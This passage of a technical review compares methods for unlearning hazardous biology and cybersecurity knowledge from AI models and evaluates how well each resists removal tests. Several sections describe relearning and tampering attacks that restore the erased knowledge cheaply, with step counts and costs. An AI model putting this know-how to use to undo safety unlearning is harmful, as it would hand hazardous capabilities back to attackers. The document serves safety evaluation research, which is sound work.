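Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to text y after prompt x, and E_F is the average over the forget set. Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set, where the average is E_R:

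L_GD(θ) = E_F[log π_θ(y|x)] − E_R[log π_θ(y|x)]

The first term has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. Using a simple classifier, Zhang, Lin and colleagues showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) that the gradient on an example stays about the same size even after the model has unlearned it, so each further step can shift the outputs by a constant amount. When they tested gradient ascent alone, the model soon produced gibberish and lost its other abilities. The retain term counteracts this, but the two terms can be badly out of balance. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a variant that weights the terms by the sizes of their gradients. This variant kept 40% more of the model's usefulness on TOFU for similar forgetting.

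Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, changes the forget term instead:

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · E_F[log(1 + r^β)], where r = π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

The original model, π_ref, stays fixed, so r is the fraction of an answer's original probability that remains. The NPO gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, 2r^β/(1 + r^β). Both r and the weight start at 1. With β = 1, once the answer is a hundred times less likely than before, the weight is about 0.02 and training has almost stopped on that example. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. With a retain term added, NPO was the first method to give reasonable results on TOFU when the model had to forget half of the authors.

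For both methods, the forget and retain texts determine what the model loses. Neither loss covers other concepts, so the model's knowledge of a pathogen missing from both sets changes only because it shares weights with what the model knows about those texts. *LUME* (2025) warns that what survives gradient difference depends on the size of the retain set, and that the result can generalise poorly to new examples. NPO's weighting may narrow its effect further, because it stops suppressing the listed answers once they are unlikely, even if answers about related pathogens are still likely.

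A model that fails direct questions about the target concept may still answer other questions about it. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tests this with facts from Wikidata, a knowledge graph that stores them as links such as "Einstein, won, Nobel Prize". Models were trained to forget facts using only direct questions, then tested on those as well as reworded questions, reversed questions, and questions that reach the answer through a chain of facts. On a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, the unlearning method NPO scored 0.64 for forgetting on direct questions, where 1 is best, and 0.60 on reworded ones. It scored only 0.41 on two- and three-step questions and 0.21 on reversed ones.

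Dahal and colleagues' own method, NEDS, is one of the exceptions that does take a list of neighbours. For each target fact it finds ten related facts in the graph and adds a training term for them:

L_NEDS(θ) = L_NPO(θ) + λ · Σₙ wₙ · [−log π_θ(yₙ|xₙ)]

The sum runs over the ten neighbours, with weights wₙ. NEDS scored 1.00 on direct, reworded and multi-step questions, and 0.73 on reversed ones. Its score for distant facts that should stay was 0.70, close to the untouched model's 0.73. NPO scored 0.94 on the same measure, oddly higher than the untouched model. But NEDS keeps the facts on its list, so if one of the ten neighbours were hazardous, the extra term would protect it.

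Dahal and colleagues explain why neighbours need protection with an inequality about how far a change in the weights spreads. Suppose an update Δθ moves the model's internal representation of prompt i, written zᵢ, by Δzᵢ. For any other prompt j,

‖Δzⱼ‖ ≥ ‖Δzᵢ‖ − L · ‖zⱼ − zᵢ‖ · ‖Δθ‖

where L limits how quickly the effect of a weight change can vary between prompts. Every prompt close enough to i must therefore move as well. The inequality matters just as much for hazardous neighbours that ought to go. Beyond a distance of ‖Δzᵢ‖/(L‖Δθ‖) the right-hand side is negative, and the inequality guarantees nothing. A concept close in meaning but far away in the model's representations may move a good deal or hardly at all.

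### Misdirecting the activations

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, leaves the answers alone and trains the activations at one layer. In the notation used here, the loss given by *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) is

L_RMU(θ) = E_F‖M_θ(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_R‖M_θ(x) − M₀(x)‖²

M_θ(x) stands for the activations of the model in training and M₀(x) for those of the original. The direction u is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training. The first term pulls the activations on forget texts towards c·u, a point unrelated to their content. The second keeps the activations on retain texts close to their original values.

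Li and colleagues found that they could compute the loss at a single layer and retrain only that layer and the two before it. The later layers don't change, so on hazardous text they receive activations they can't use. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) concluded that RMU works when c, the strength of the push, is larger than the usual length of the forget activations. The paper's adaptive version of RMU sets c to that length times a factor, which the developer still has to tune.

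The added vector doesn't have to be random for the model's score to fall. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a close relative of RMU that adds a vector to the original activations. Adding a random vector lowered the WMDP score of Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, from 54.4% to 25.6%. Adding a vector for truthfulness lowered it to 28.2% and also made the model more truthful, raising its score on one test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9%. When the activations' component along a random direction was removed instead, the model still scored 50.2% on WMDP. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to every concept's direction, so removing the component along it takes away little, whereas adding a large vector along it overwhelms the original activations.

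RMU therefore affects other texts that the retrained layers process like the forget texts. It may disrupt harmless texts that resemble the forget texts at the chosen layer and leave intact hazardous ones that don't. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises the method for disturbing activations without regard to the features in them, even though hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer, the retrained layers and the size of the push separately, and notes that these settings control how localised the changes are.

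CUT, a variant described in one version of Li and colleagues' paper, comes closer to taking a list of topics. It starts from keywords such as "bioterrorism" and "penetration testing". For each keyword, it subtracts the activations for "You are an expert at" the topic from those for "You are a novice at" it. It then pushes the activations for each batch of forget texts along one of these differences, chosen at random rather than matched to the texts' subject. What gets pushed therefore still depends on the forget texts, and the keywords affect only the direction.

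### Imitating a novice

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, also contrast experts with novices, but they work on the model's predictions. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), runs the original model on each forget text three times: without an introduction, with one that presents the text as the work of an expert in bioweapons (c₋), and with one that presents it as the work of a novice (c₊). It combines the three predictions into a target:

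P_erased(X) ∝ P(X) · [P(X|c₊) / P(X|c₋)]^η

Suppose a technical term has a probability of 0.20 as the next word without an introduction, 0.40 after the expert introduction and 0.05 after the novice one. With η = 1, its new weight is 0.20 × 0.05/0.40, or 0.025. A vaguer word with probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10 in the same three cases gets a weight of 0.20. The vaguer word goes from half as likely as the technical term to eight times as likely.

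ELM then trains low-rank adapters (small additions to the weights) in the early layers until the model matches this target on the forget texts. A second loss preserves the model's original predictions on a retain set. For smaller models, a third loss trains the model on text generated from the target so that it still writes fluently when asked about the erased subject.

What ELM removes depends on the forget texts, the retain texts and the introductions, which include keywords for the concept. An expert in bioweapons presumably knows about many pathogens, so the contrast between introductions could suppress terms for all of them, but only where they occur in the training texts. Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 passages for biology and 1,000 for cybersecurity, each at most 700 characters long. They say the retain set should preserve related but safe concepts, but they also describe its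 texts as unrelated to the erased concept. Unrelated texts would do little to preserve related concepts.

### Steering an image model away from a concept

ELM borrows its idea from a method for image generators. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step. To do so, it predicts the noise ε in the current image xₜ at step t, either with a prompt c or without one. The difference between the two predictions shows which way the prompt pulls the image. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, train the model to go the other way:

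ε_new(xₜ, c, t) ← ε_old(xₜ, t) − η · [ε_old(xₜ, c, t) − ε_old(xₜ, t)]

In ESD, if one entry of the prediction is 0.5 without the prompt and 0.8 with it, the new target at η = 1 is 0.2. The method needs only the concept's name. It generates its own training images and has no retain set.

The developer controls how widely ESD erases a concept mainly by choosing which weights to retrain. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, which bring the prompt's text into the model. After it erased "Van Gogh", the style disappeared when a prompt named him, and other artists' styles changed little. ESD-u retrains the other layers, and when given the same two words, it removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from many artists' pictures. Developers want this wider effect when erasing nudity, because a model can produce nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

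ESD is still a standard baseline, for example in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), but later work has found its target too loosely specified. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something completely unrelated and to distort unrelated images. *CRCE* (2025) argues that ESD ignores how concepts relate in meaning, and aims to treat other expressions for the target separately from concepts that should be kept.

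Many newer methods name a replacement: the model should respond to the target's name as it used to respond to something else. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, write this as

min over Δ of D(f_new(target), f_old(replacement)) + λ · D(f_new(others), f_old(others))

where f is the model's response, D measures how much two responses differ and Δ is the change in the weights. They held everything else fixed and tried five kinds of replacement on ten concepts. Replacements that overlapped with the target removed the least but did little damage. Distant, unrelated ones removed more and did the most damage, both to the target's neighbours and to concepts in general. The best balance came from siblings, which belong to the same category as the target but can't be the same thing, such as another breed of dog for a corgi.

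SELECT uses a language model to generate siblings of the target concept and discards those that call up too many of the target's associations. After erasing "blood", for example, a prompt with "red", "wound" and "stain" could still produce bloodstains. SELECT ranks the remaining siblings by how naturally they fit into prompts written for the target, uses the top one to replace the target, and adds the next best to a list of concepts to preserve.

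Across nine erased objects, a classifier still recognised the object in 35.6% of images when the erasure used fixed replacements such as "sky", but in only 0.5% when it used SELECT. For synonyms and variants of the objects, the rates were 44.1% with fixed replacements and 7.6% with SELECT. Neighbouring concepts survived about equally well under both methods. SELECT's 7.6% is an average, and for garbage trucks the classifier still recognised synonyms and variants in 22% of images.

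| Method | What specifies the target | What else fixes its reach | Neighbours it takes as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Forget texts | Retain texts | None |
| NPO | Forget texts | Retain texts (if used), β | None |
| RMU | Forget texts | Retain texts, layer, size of push | None |
| ELM | Forget texts, expert and novice introductions | Retain texts, layers with adapters | None |
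| ESD | Concept's name | Weights retrained | None |
| SELECT | Concept's name | Replacement concept, erasure method used with it | Siblings to keep |
| NEDS | Questions about the fact | Knowledge graph | Ten facts to keep |

A developer can always add texts about adjacent concepts to the forget or retain set, but the five basic methods don't require them. When a method does take a list of adjacent concepts, they are usually ones to keep. For example, UCE, a formula-based method for image models, accepts concepts to preserve, and its developers had ChatGPT choose them, according to *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024). Developers mostly rely on the erasure spreading to hazardous neighbours by itself.

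### The standard score

To compare methods for language models, researchers usually report two averages: accuracy on WMDP, which should fall towards 25%, and accuracy on a general test, which should hold. The general test is usually MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. These are Gandikota and colleagues' results for ELM and RMU:

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
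|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 82.7% | 61.8% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | ELM | 33.1% | 27.1% | 78.4% |

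The methods work well by this score. On Zephyr, ELM removed nearly nine-tenths of the model's above-chance accuracy on biology questions and lowered its MMLU score by two points. ELM's lead over RMU on Llama 3 is large, but some of the gap may come from tuning, because RMU's results depend heavily on the layer chosen and how far it pushes the activations. Gandikota and colleagues also measured how fluently the models write about the erased subject. ELM's text was much more fluent than RMU's on Zephyr, but RMU did better on the instruction-trained Llama 3.

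A biology score of 29.7% is close to the 25% expected from guessing, but guesses on 1,273 questions would typically land within about 1.2 points of 25%, so a gap of 4.7 points is very unlikely to be luck. The model still does better than chance on some questions, and the average doesn't show which. It could be slightly better than chance on every topic or fully accurate on a few.

The second possibility is serious. Suppose 20 of the 1,273 questions concern one pathogen, and the model answers all of those correctly and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is

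(20 + 0.25 × 1,253) / 1,273 = 26.2%,

which looks like nearly perfect unlearning. If the pathogen doesn't appear in the test at all, keeping it has no effect on the score.

Large losses in a few subjects can also go unnoticed in an average MMLU score. RMU lowered Zephyr's score by one point, which could reflect a small loss in every subject, or a loss of about 28 points in each of two subjects of average size and no change in the other 55. Li and colleagues reported losses in virology and computer security that are closer to the second pattern.

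Average scores on WMDP and MMLU, even taken together, don't show whether a model has erased the right material. WMDP covers the target, and MMLU mostly covers distant subjects such as history, law and mathematics, so neither systematically tests the concepts near the target. One model might forget only the material in WMDP's questions and still know about every other dangerous pathogen. Another might also forget those pathogens and most of vaccine research. Both could score 27% on WMDP and 57% on MMLU, even though the first erased less than its developer intended and the second erased more.

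TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, partly fills this gap. It tests the model on the other invented authors, then real authors, then general facts, so the questions move gradually away from the forget set. But the model should keep all three kinds of knowledge, and TOFU combines the results into one usefulness score. It has no similar series of questions for related knowledge that the model should forget.

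### A recent method for dual-use knowledge

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, works directly on the region next to the target. Published in October 2026, the method starts from harmless questions matched to hazardous ones, such as checking a security patch and exploiting the flaw it fixes. It runs the harmless questions through the model and finds the directions V that account for 95% of their activations' squared length. In the layers that it edits, these take up only about 8% of the dimensions. It then restricts every change to the weights W to the remaining directions:

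W′ = W + ΔW · (I − VVᵀ)

If an activation h lies entirely within the protected directions, (I − VVᵀ)h is zero, so the edit does not change it. Under this constraint, one version of the method runs a bounded form of gradient ascent on hazardous texts, and another calculates the edit directly.

Ronchetti tested both versions on four recent models with three or four billion parameters. In the trained version, Qwen3.5-4B's rate of complying with hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and it still answered all 519 matched harmless requests. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so someone who can narrow a problem down to four options could still use the model to choose between them. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusing and does not erase the facts. SmolLM3-3B, which almost never refused before the edit, still complied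 with nearly every hazardous request afterwards.

Protecting the harmless directions could limit forgetting, because it also protects any part of a hazardous activation that lies in those directions. That can't be the main explanation for Qwen, since the same training without the protection still left WMDP accuracy at 47.3%. The trade-off was clearer on Granite-4.2-3B, where WMDP accuracy fell from 38.4% to 28.1% but MMLU fell from 52.4% to 32.3%. Raising the protected share of harmless activations from 95% to 99% brought MMLU back up to 43.3%, but also raised WMDP to 33.3%. In every setting where WMDP accuracy fell substantially, so did MMLU.

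Ronchetti did not run RMU or NPO on these models, so the results don't show whether the older methods would have done better. They do show how much a model's results can differ between two behavioural tests, one that counts refusals and one that counts correct choices. The score on harmless requests measures only how often the model complied, so a model that got every question about patches wrong could also score 100%.

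## The view that erasure is complete when the knowledge is costly to bring back

The third view judges an erasure by how much effort it takes to undo. Test questions measure a model as it stands, but anyone who has the weights can train it further, and some companies let customers retrain models whose weights stay secret. If a short round of training brings back everything an unlearning method seemed to remove, the developer has gained little.

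Given enough data, retraining can teach a model almost anything, so a measured effort means little without a yardstick. The usual one is a model that never learned the material. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), set a condition equivalent to this:

Acc(R(M_unlearned)) ≤ Acc(R(M_never))

R is a given round of retraining, and Acc is accuracy on forget-set examples that the retraining left out. Suppose an unlearned model and a model that never learned the material both start at 25% accuracy, and retraining raises the first to 65% but the second to only 30%. New learning can then account for about five of the unlearned model's 40-point gain, and the other 35 points suggest that it still had the knowledge.

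Siddiqui and colleagues could test this directly because they used image classifiers small enough to train again from scratch. Their forget set was a tenth of the aeroplane pictures in the training data, chosen for being unusual. After unlearning, the classifiers recognised about half of these pictures, as did a classifier that had never seen them. The researchers then trained all the classifiers further on the retain set alone, which contained none of these pictures. For many unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes rose to nearly 100%, while the classifier that had never seen them stayed at 50%. The further training can't have taught the classifiers to recognise these pictures, because it didn't include them.

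The unlearned classifiers differed from the one trained from scratch only on unusual pictures. A classifier can recognise a typical aeroplane from having seen others, so they all behaved alike on typical pictures. The same problem arises with any fact a model can work out from its other knowledge.

Studies of hazardous knowledge in language models seldom have such a comparison model, so most use indirect controls instead.

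### Relearning from a few harmless examples

The best-known relearning experiments date from 2024. Researchers already knew that retraining on the whole forget set could reverse RMU, so these experiments limited what the retraining data contained.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained unlearned models on text that contained no direct answers to the test questions. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. They picked one book by each author and retrained the model on questions and answers from the forget set that never mentioned that book. After light unlearning, the retrained model named the missing book more than 70% of the time. Heavier unlearning made the book harder to recover, and the rate fell again beyond 40 steps of retraining. In a similar experiment on the Harry Potter books, they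 removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the retraining texts, and the model still returned to answering "Hermione Granger".

Hu and colleagues found public articles on subjects related to fifteen WMDP questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and had a language model write general paragraphs from the articles. They tested the retrained models on 70 questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 rated the answers. On one question about influenza, the rating fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after retraining on two public articles. The rating measures relevance, so a fluent but wrong answer could also score well.

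In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) needed only ten examples to bring back unlearned knowledge. They compared RMU and NPO with DPO, a common way to train refusals, all on Zephyr 7B. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions.

| Method | Before retraining | After ten retain-set examples | After five forget-set examples |
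|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 47.4% |
| DPO (trained refusal) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 57.3% |

After retraining on ten retain-set examples, the RMU model regained 93% of the original model's margin over guessing, and the NPO model regained 70%. Retraining on a thousand fully restored all three unlearned models. Łucki and colleagues also recovered much of the knowledge without any retraining, and concluded that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, as refusal training does. NPO resisted recovery best, but it reduced the model's general ability more than RMU did.

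They call the ten examples unrelated because the retain set doesn't overlap with the forget set. But they describe a retain set as material worth keeping, "e.g. general biology", which is close in meaning to the target and is the kind of text Li and colleagues had kept out of their own retain set. So "unrelated" means only that the examples don't contain the answers, and their subjects may still be closely related to the target. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) likewise reports that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after RMU and one other method.

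### Whether retraining reveals knowledge or teaches it

Even if all these figures are correct, the knowledge may not have survived. The retraining texts might contain the missing facts in another form, or allow the model to infer them. Retraining could also help the model handle the test format, or repair general damage from the unlearning.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to rule out the first possibility. They start from a definition: unlearning fully removes a fact if the resulting weights would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the fact been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the year had been 1949, nobody should be able to tell from the unlearned weights. In symbols,

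I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where θ stands for the original weights, U for the unlearning process and Y for the correct answer. This resembles the definition of perfect erasure in activations, but it applies to the weights, which hold the knowledge whether or not a question calls it up.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so researchers estimate it using facts that give no clue to one another. For instance, knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help anyone guess when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. Researchers try to erase all the facts from the model, retrain it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the rest. If it answers correctly, those facts must have still been in its weights.

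They built four such sets: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into distant subjects, a version of WMDP with related questions removed, and invented people with random birth years. The WMDP version kept only 785 of 3,260 questions. Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for evaluation. The main model was Llama 3 8B, and the unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers.

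They report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The rate was at least 88% for every method on the three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training. With RMU on the historical dates, accuracy came back even after much stronger unlearning, which cut accuracy to 25% on material the model should keep.

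The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 36% from guessing alone. A recovery rate of 88% would correspond to a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the original model's margin over chance, so most of the knowledge was still present even after correcting for guessing.

This answers most of the objection for isolated facts. Practising multiple-choice questions can't supply a date that the model doesn't have, and the original model gets the same practice. For the invented birthdays, Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score was 31.2%, so learning some birthdays barely helps with the others. They have no such control for the other three sets, because the model had already been trained on those facts. General knowledge or clues in the answer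 options could help more with those sets.

The birthdays also gave a different result. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. The model had learned these facts in a short extra round of training, which may have made them easier to remove. Small flaws in the data also affected the result. In an earlier version of the data, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining did bring the information back.

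To check whether the test can detect knowledge that is certainly there, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. A high score after retraining is therefore good evidence that knowledge survived, but a low score is weaker evidence of removal, because retraining on some facts might not recover others hidden in a different way. The design also can't test connected knowledge or skills such as programming, where learning one part helps with the rest, and much hazardous knowledge is probably of that kind.

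A different check is needed to tell whether retraining has only repaired damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes one model that had collapsed after gradient ascent and improved with retraining because it partly worked again, not because the targeted knowledge had returned. Three collapsed versions of another model hardly recovered, gaining at most 1.2 percentage points, so a collapsed model can look resistant to relearning when it is only broken.

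Newer protocols include the missing controls. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) uses separate material for retraining and testing, and gives the same amount of retraining to a model that was trained only on the retain set.

### Eight methods under eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, made the broadest comparison. They applied eight unlearning methods to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and saved versions at several stages, which gave them 65 models. They tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge with eleven attacks, five that changed only the text given to the model and six that changed its activations or weights.

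They first gave each model an unlearning score,

S = [(W − W′) − (u − u′)] / (W − 0.25),

where W and W′ are accuracy on WMDP's biology questions before and after unlearning, and u and u′ are a weighted average of three tests of general ability. For representation rerouting (RR), a method that redirects the model's activations on hazardous text, WMDP accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01. The score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96, where 1 is ideal.

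| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP biology | After the best input attack | After the best attack on the model | Conversation test, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RR | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

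The other three methods ended at 64% or 65% accuracy after the best attack on the model. ELM had one of the two highest scores before the attacks, but afterwards the model's accuracy was as high as if nothing had been unlearned. TAR, which trains a model to resist retraining, held accuracy down to 36%. But the TAR model had trouble producing fluent text, so Che and colleagues call its resistance unremarkable.

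Retraining was among the most effective attacks. It never took more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by over 25 points. Some of the retraining used papers from the forget set, so it could have taught the model something, but accuracy rose so quickly that this is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

These results also matter for models whose weights stay secret. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much as the best of the five input attacks. On 60 of the 65, it recovered at least as much as an undisclosed attack by the UK AI Security Institute. Retraining can therefore give a cautious estimate of what someone might eventually obtain through questions alone, although it doesn't prove that such questions exist.

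### Newer methods

Unlearning methods have improved since then, but none of the newer results shows that a language model has forgotten hazardous knowledge as thoroughly as if it had never learned it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that resists relearning better than gradient ascent and NPO but falls short of a model trained without the forget set. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a second training stage after unlearning, which reduced recovery for all four methods it was added to, whether the retraining data contained forgotten material or was ordinary instruction data.

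A high score before retraining is a poor predictor of what happens after it. In *BLADE* (2026), the new method had the best combined score of eight methods on one version of TOFU, 0.97 compared with 0.64 for NPO, but both it and the runner-up did worse after the model was retrained on the forget set. This test has a weakness, because training on the forget set also teaches its contents to a model that never knew them.

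All these results come from TOFU, which uses facts about invented authors that a model learns in a short extra round of training. If Deeb and Roger are right that such facts are easier to remove, these results may overstate how hard it is to bring back erased knowledge of virology.

The retraining data matters too. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared three kinds of data and included a reference model trained only on the retain set. Some unlearned models seemed robust when retrained only on retained material, but recovered most of the forgotten content when the data also included forget-set examples. One training algorithm restored nothing for any unlearning method, and another ruined every model's general ability. Neither outcome is evidence about the unlearning, so a claim of robustness needs evidence that the retraining could have restored the forgotten content.

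Some methods also make retraining harder without removing any knowledge, so a model can pass a test based on retraining effort while the knowledge remains in its weights. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise. After trying many more retraining settings, they reached the same accuracy as they did by retraining the original model.

### Shared syntax instead of shared topic

Researchers call it benign relearning when retraining on harmless texts brings back unlearned knowledge. A natural explanation is that the texts share a topic with the lost knowledge. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, seemed to confirm this when it sorted retraining texts by how close they were to the target knowledge and found that closer texts brought back more of it.

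Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in that comparison. BLUR trained on each set of texts for one pass, but the sets differed in size, so some models got more training steps than others. Recovery rose and fell during training, so measuring it only at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and used the peak recovery, closely related texts lost most of their advantage. For Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler brought back about as much knowledge as a description of the characters.

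They propose syntax as the main cause, and measure it by how few single-character edits turn one sentence into another:

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

Here d is the number of edits and |s| is the length of a sentence. The phrases "born in Rome" and "born in Oslo" are both twelve characters long and differ by four substitutions, so their similarity is 0.67.

In one experiment on TOFU, researchers made a model forget ten authors and tested whether it could still give an author's full name from a date and place of birth. They retrained the model on one of two sets of questions. The first had other questions about the same authors, and its average similarity to the test questions was 0.23. The second had questions in the same form as the test but about different authors, and its average similarity was 0.45. Retraining on the second set brought back more names under all three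 unlearning methods. For example, after unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set restored no names, while a few steps on the second restored some.

The first set contained names that the model was supposed to have forgotten, in questions such as where a named author was born, which makes the set's failure more striking. Part of the reason may be that a model trained to go from a name to a birthplace doesn't necessarily learn to go from the birthplace to the name.

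A second test used knowledge from the model's original training. Yoon and colleagues made a model forget Harry Potter and tested it on ten trivia questions. Retraining on passages about the characters had little effect on the model's score, although the passages fully or partly answered five of the questions. Retraining on similarly worded trivia about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday, raised the score much more, sometimes to its original level or higher.

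Their explanation is that unlearning suppresses the standard wording of an answer more than the fact it contains. They divide the model's average loss on the words of the template ("The full name of the author is …") by its loss on the name. This ratio rose during unlearning, so the template became harder to produce by a larger factor than the name did. Retraining on sentences of the same form restores the template and, with it, the name. When they reworded the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, the ratio approached 1. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, retraining no longer brought the names back.

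The evidence is weaker for scientific text. Yoon and colleagues took a paper about ACE, an enzyme involved in blood pressure, and replaced its key terms with nonsense while keeping the sentence structure. Retraining the model on this version almost fully restored its answers. But the nonsense version still named the enzyme and contained phrases such as "coordinates a catalytic", so it shared more than syntax with the original.

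Relearning does not by itself show which concepts a model links. Retraining on smallpox texts might bring back answers about anthrax because the two are neighbours inside the model, but also because the texts have the same form or because a single mechanism was suppressing both. Such recovery can extend to distant subjects. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, retraining on subjects such as chemistry brought back answers about business, and both sets of questions were multiple choice. To show a link between topics, an evaluator would have to compare texts of the same form and length on near and distant subjects.

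The syntax explanation does not weaken the evidence that the knowledge survived. If the model correctly gives Harry Potter's birthday after being retrained on questions about Frodo, it still had that information, because the questions don't contain it.

### Filtering the training data

The surest way to get a model that never learned hazardous knowledge is to filter hazardous texts out of the training data before training begins. Later training then has to teach the model that knowledge for the first time, except for what the model can infer from the remaining texts.

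O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with language models and information related to biological threats. According to a later summary in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), restoring the lost performance of a model with 6.9 billion parameters took up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. Che and colleagues needed at most 16 steps to undo unlearning on a model of similar size. The data and the steps differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the first is a rough baseline for the second. If teaching the material to a model without it takes thousands of steps, 16 steps can't have taught most of what the unlearned models recovered.

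A filtered model can meet the yardstick and still be unsafe. In a University of Oxford (2025) announcement of the study, Casper said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such retraining run now costs about $50 for someone who already has suitable data and the skill to use it. Erasure can therefore meet the third view's requirement and still be cheap to reverse, because teaching the material is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

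Filtering seems fairly selective. Maiwald and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 filtering work, *Deep Ignorance*, and a 2026 study of filtering individual tokens as evidence that filtering lowers performance on the filtered subject and leaves most other abilities intact. They cite only the last two as evidence that its effects are durable.

Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, ran their own experiments on protein language models and published them in October 2026. These models learn from amino acid sequences as ordinary language models learn from text, and can predict, for example, how a mutation affects a protein. Black, Hanke and colleagues note in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) that filtering the training data is the usual safeguard for related models trained on genomes. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million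 to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins, so they could compare each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, which is seldom possible for large language models.

The filters were selective. Scaling up from the smallest model to the largest raised the rank correlation for predictions of mutation effects in viral proteins by 0.196 without a filter, but by only 0.071 when the filter removed all viral proteins. For other proteins, the improvement was about 0.23 with or without the filter. Larger models lost more from filtering, mainly because the larger unfiltered models had learned more about viruses.

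The effect didn't last once the models were trained on the removed sequences. Even for the largest model, restoring full performance took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be a bigger obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has tested this. The true cost could also be lower than measured, since Maiwald and colleagues tried only one kind of retraining. Their tests measure how well a model predicts properties of viral proteins, not whether it would help anyone cause harm.

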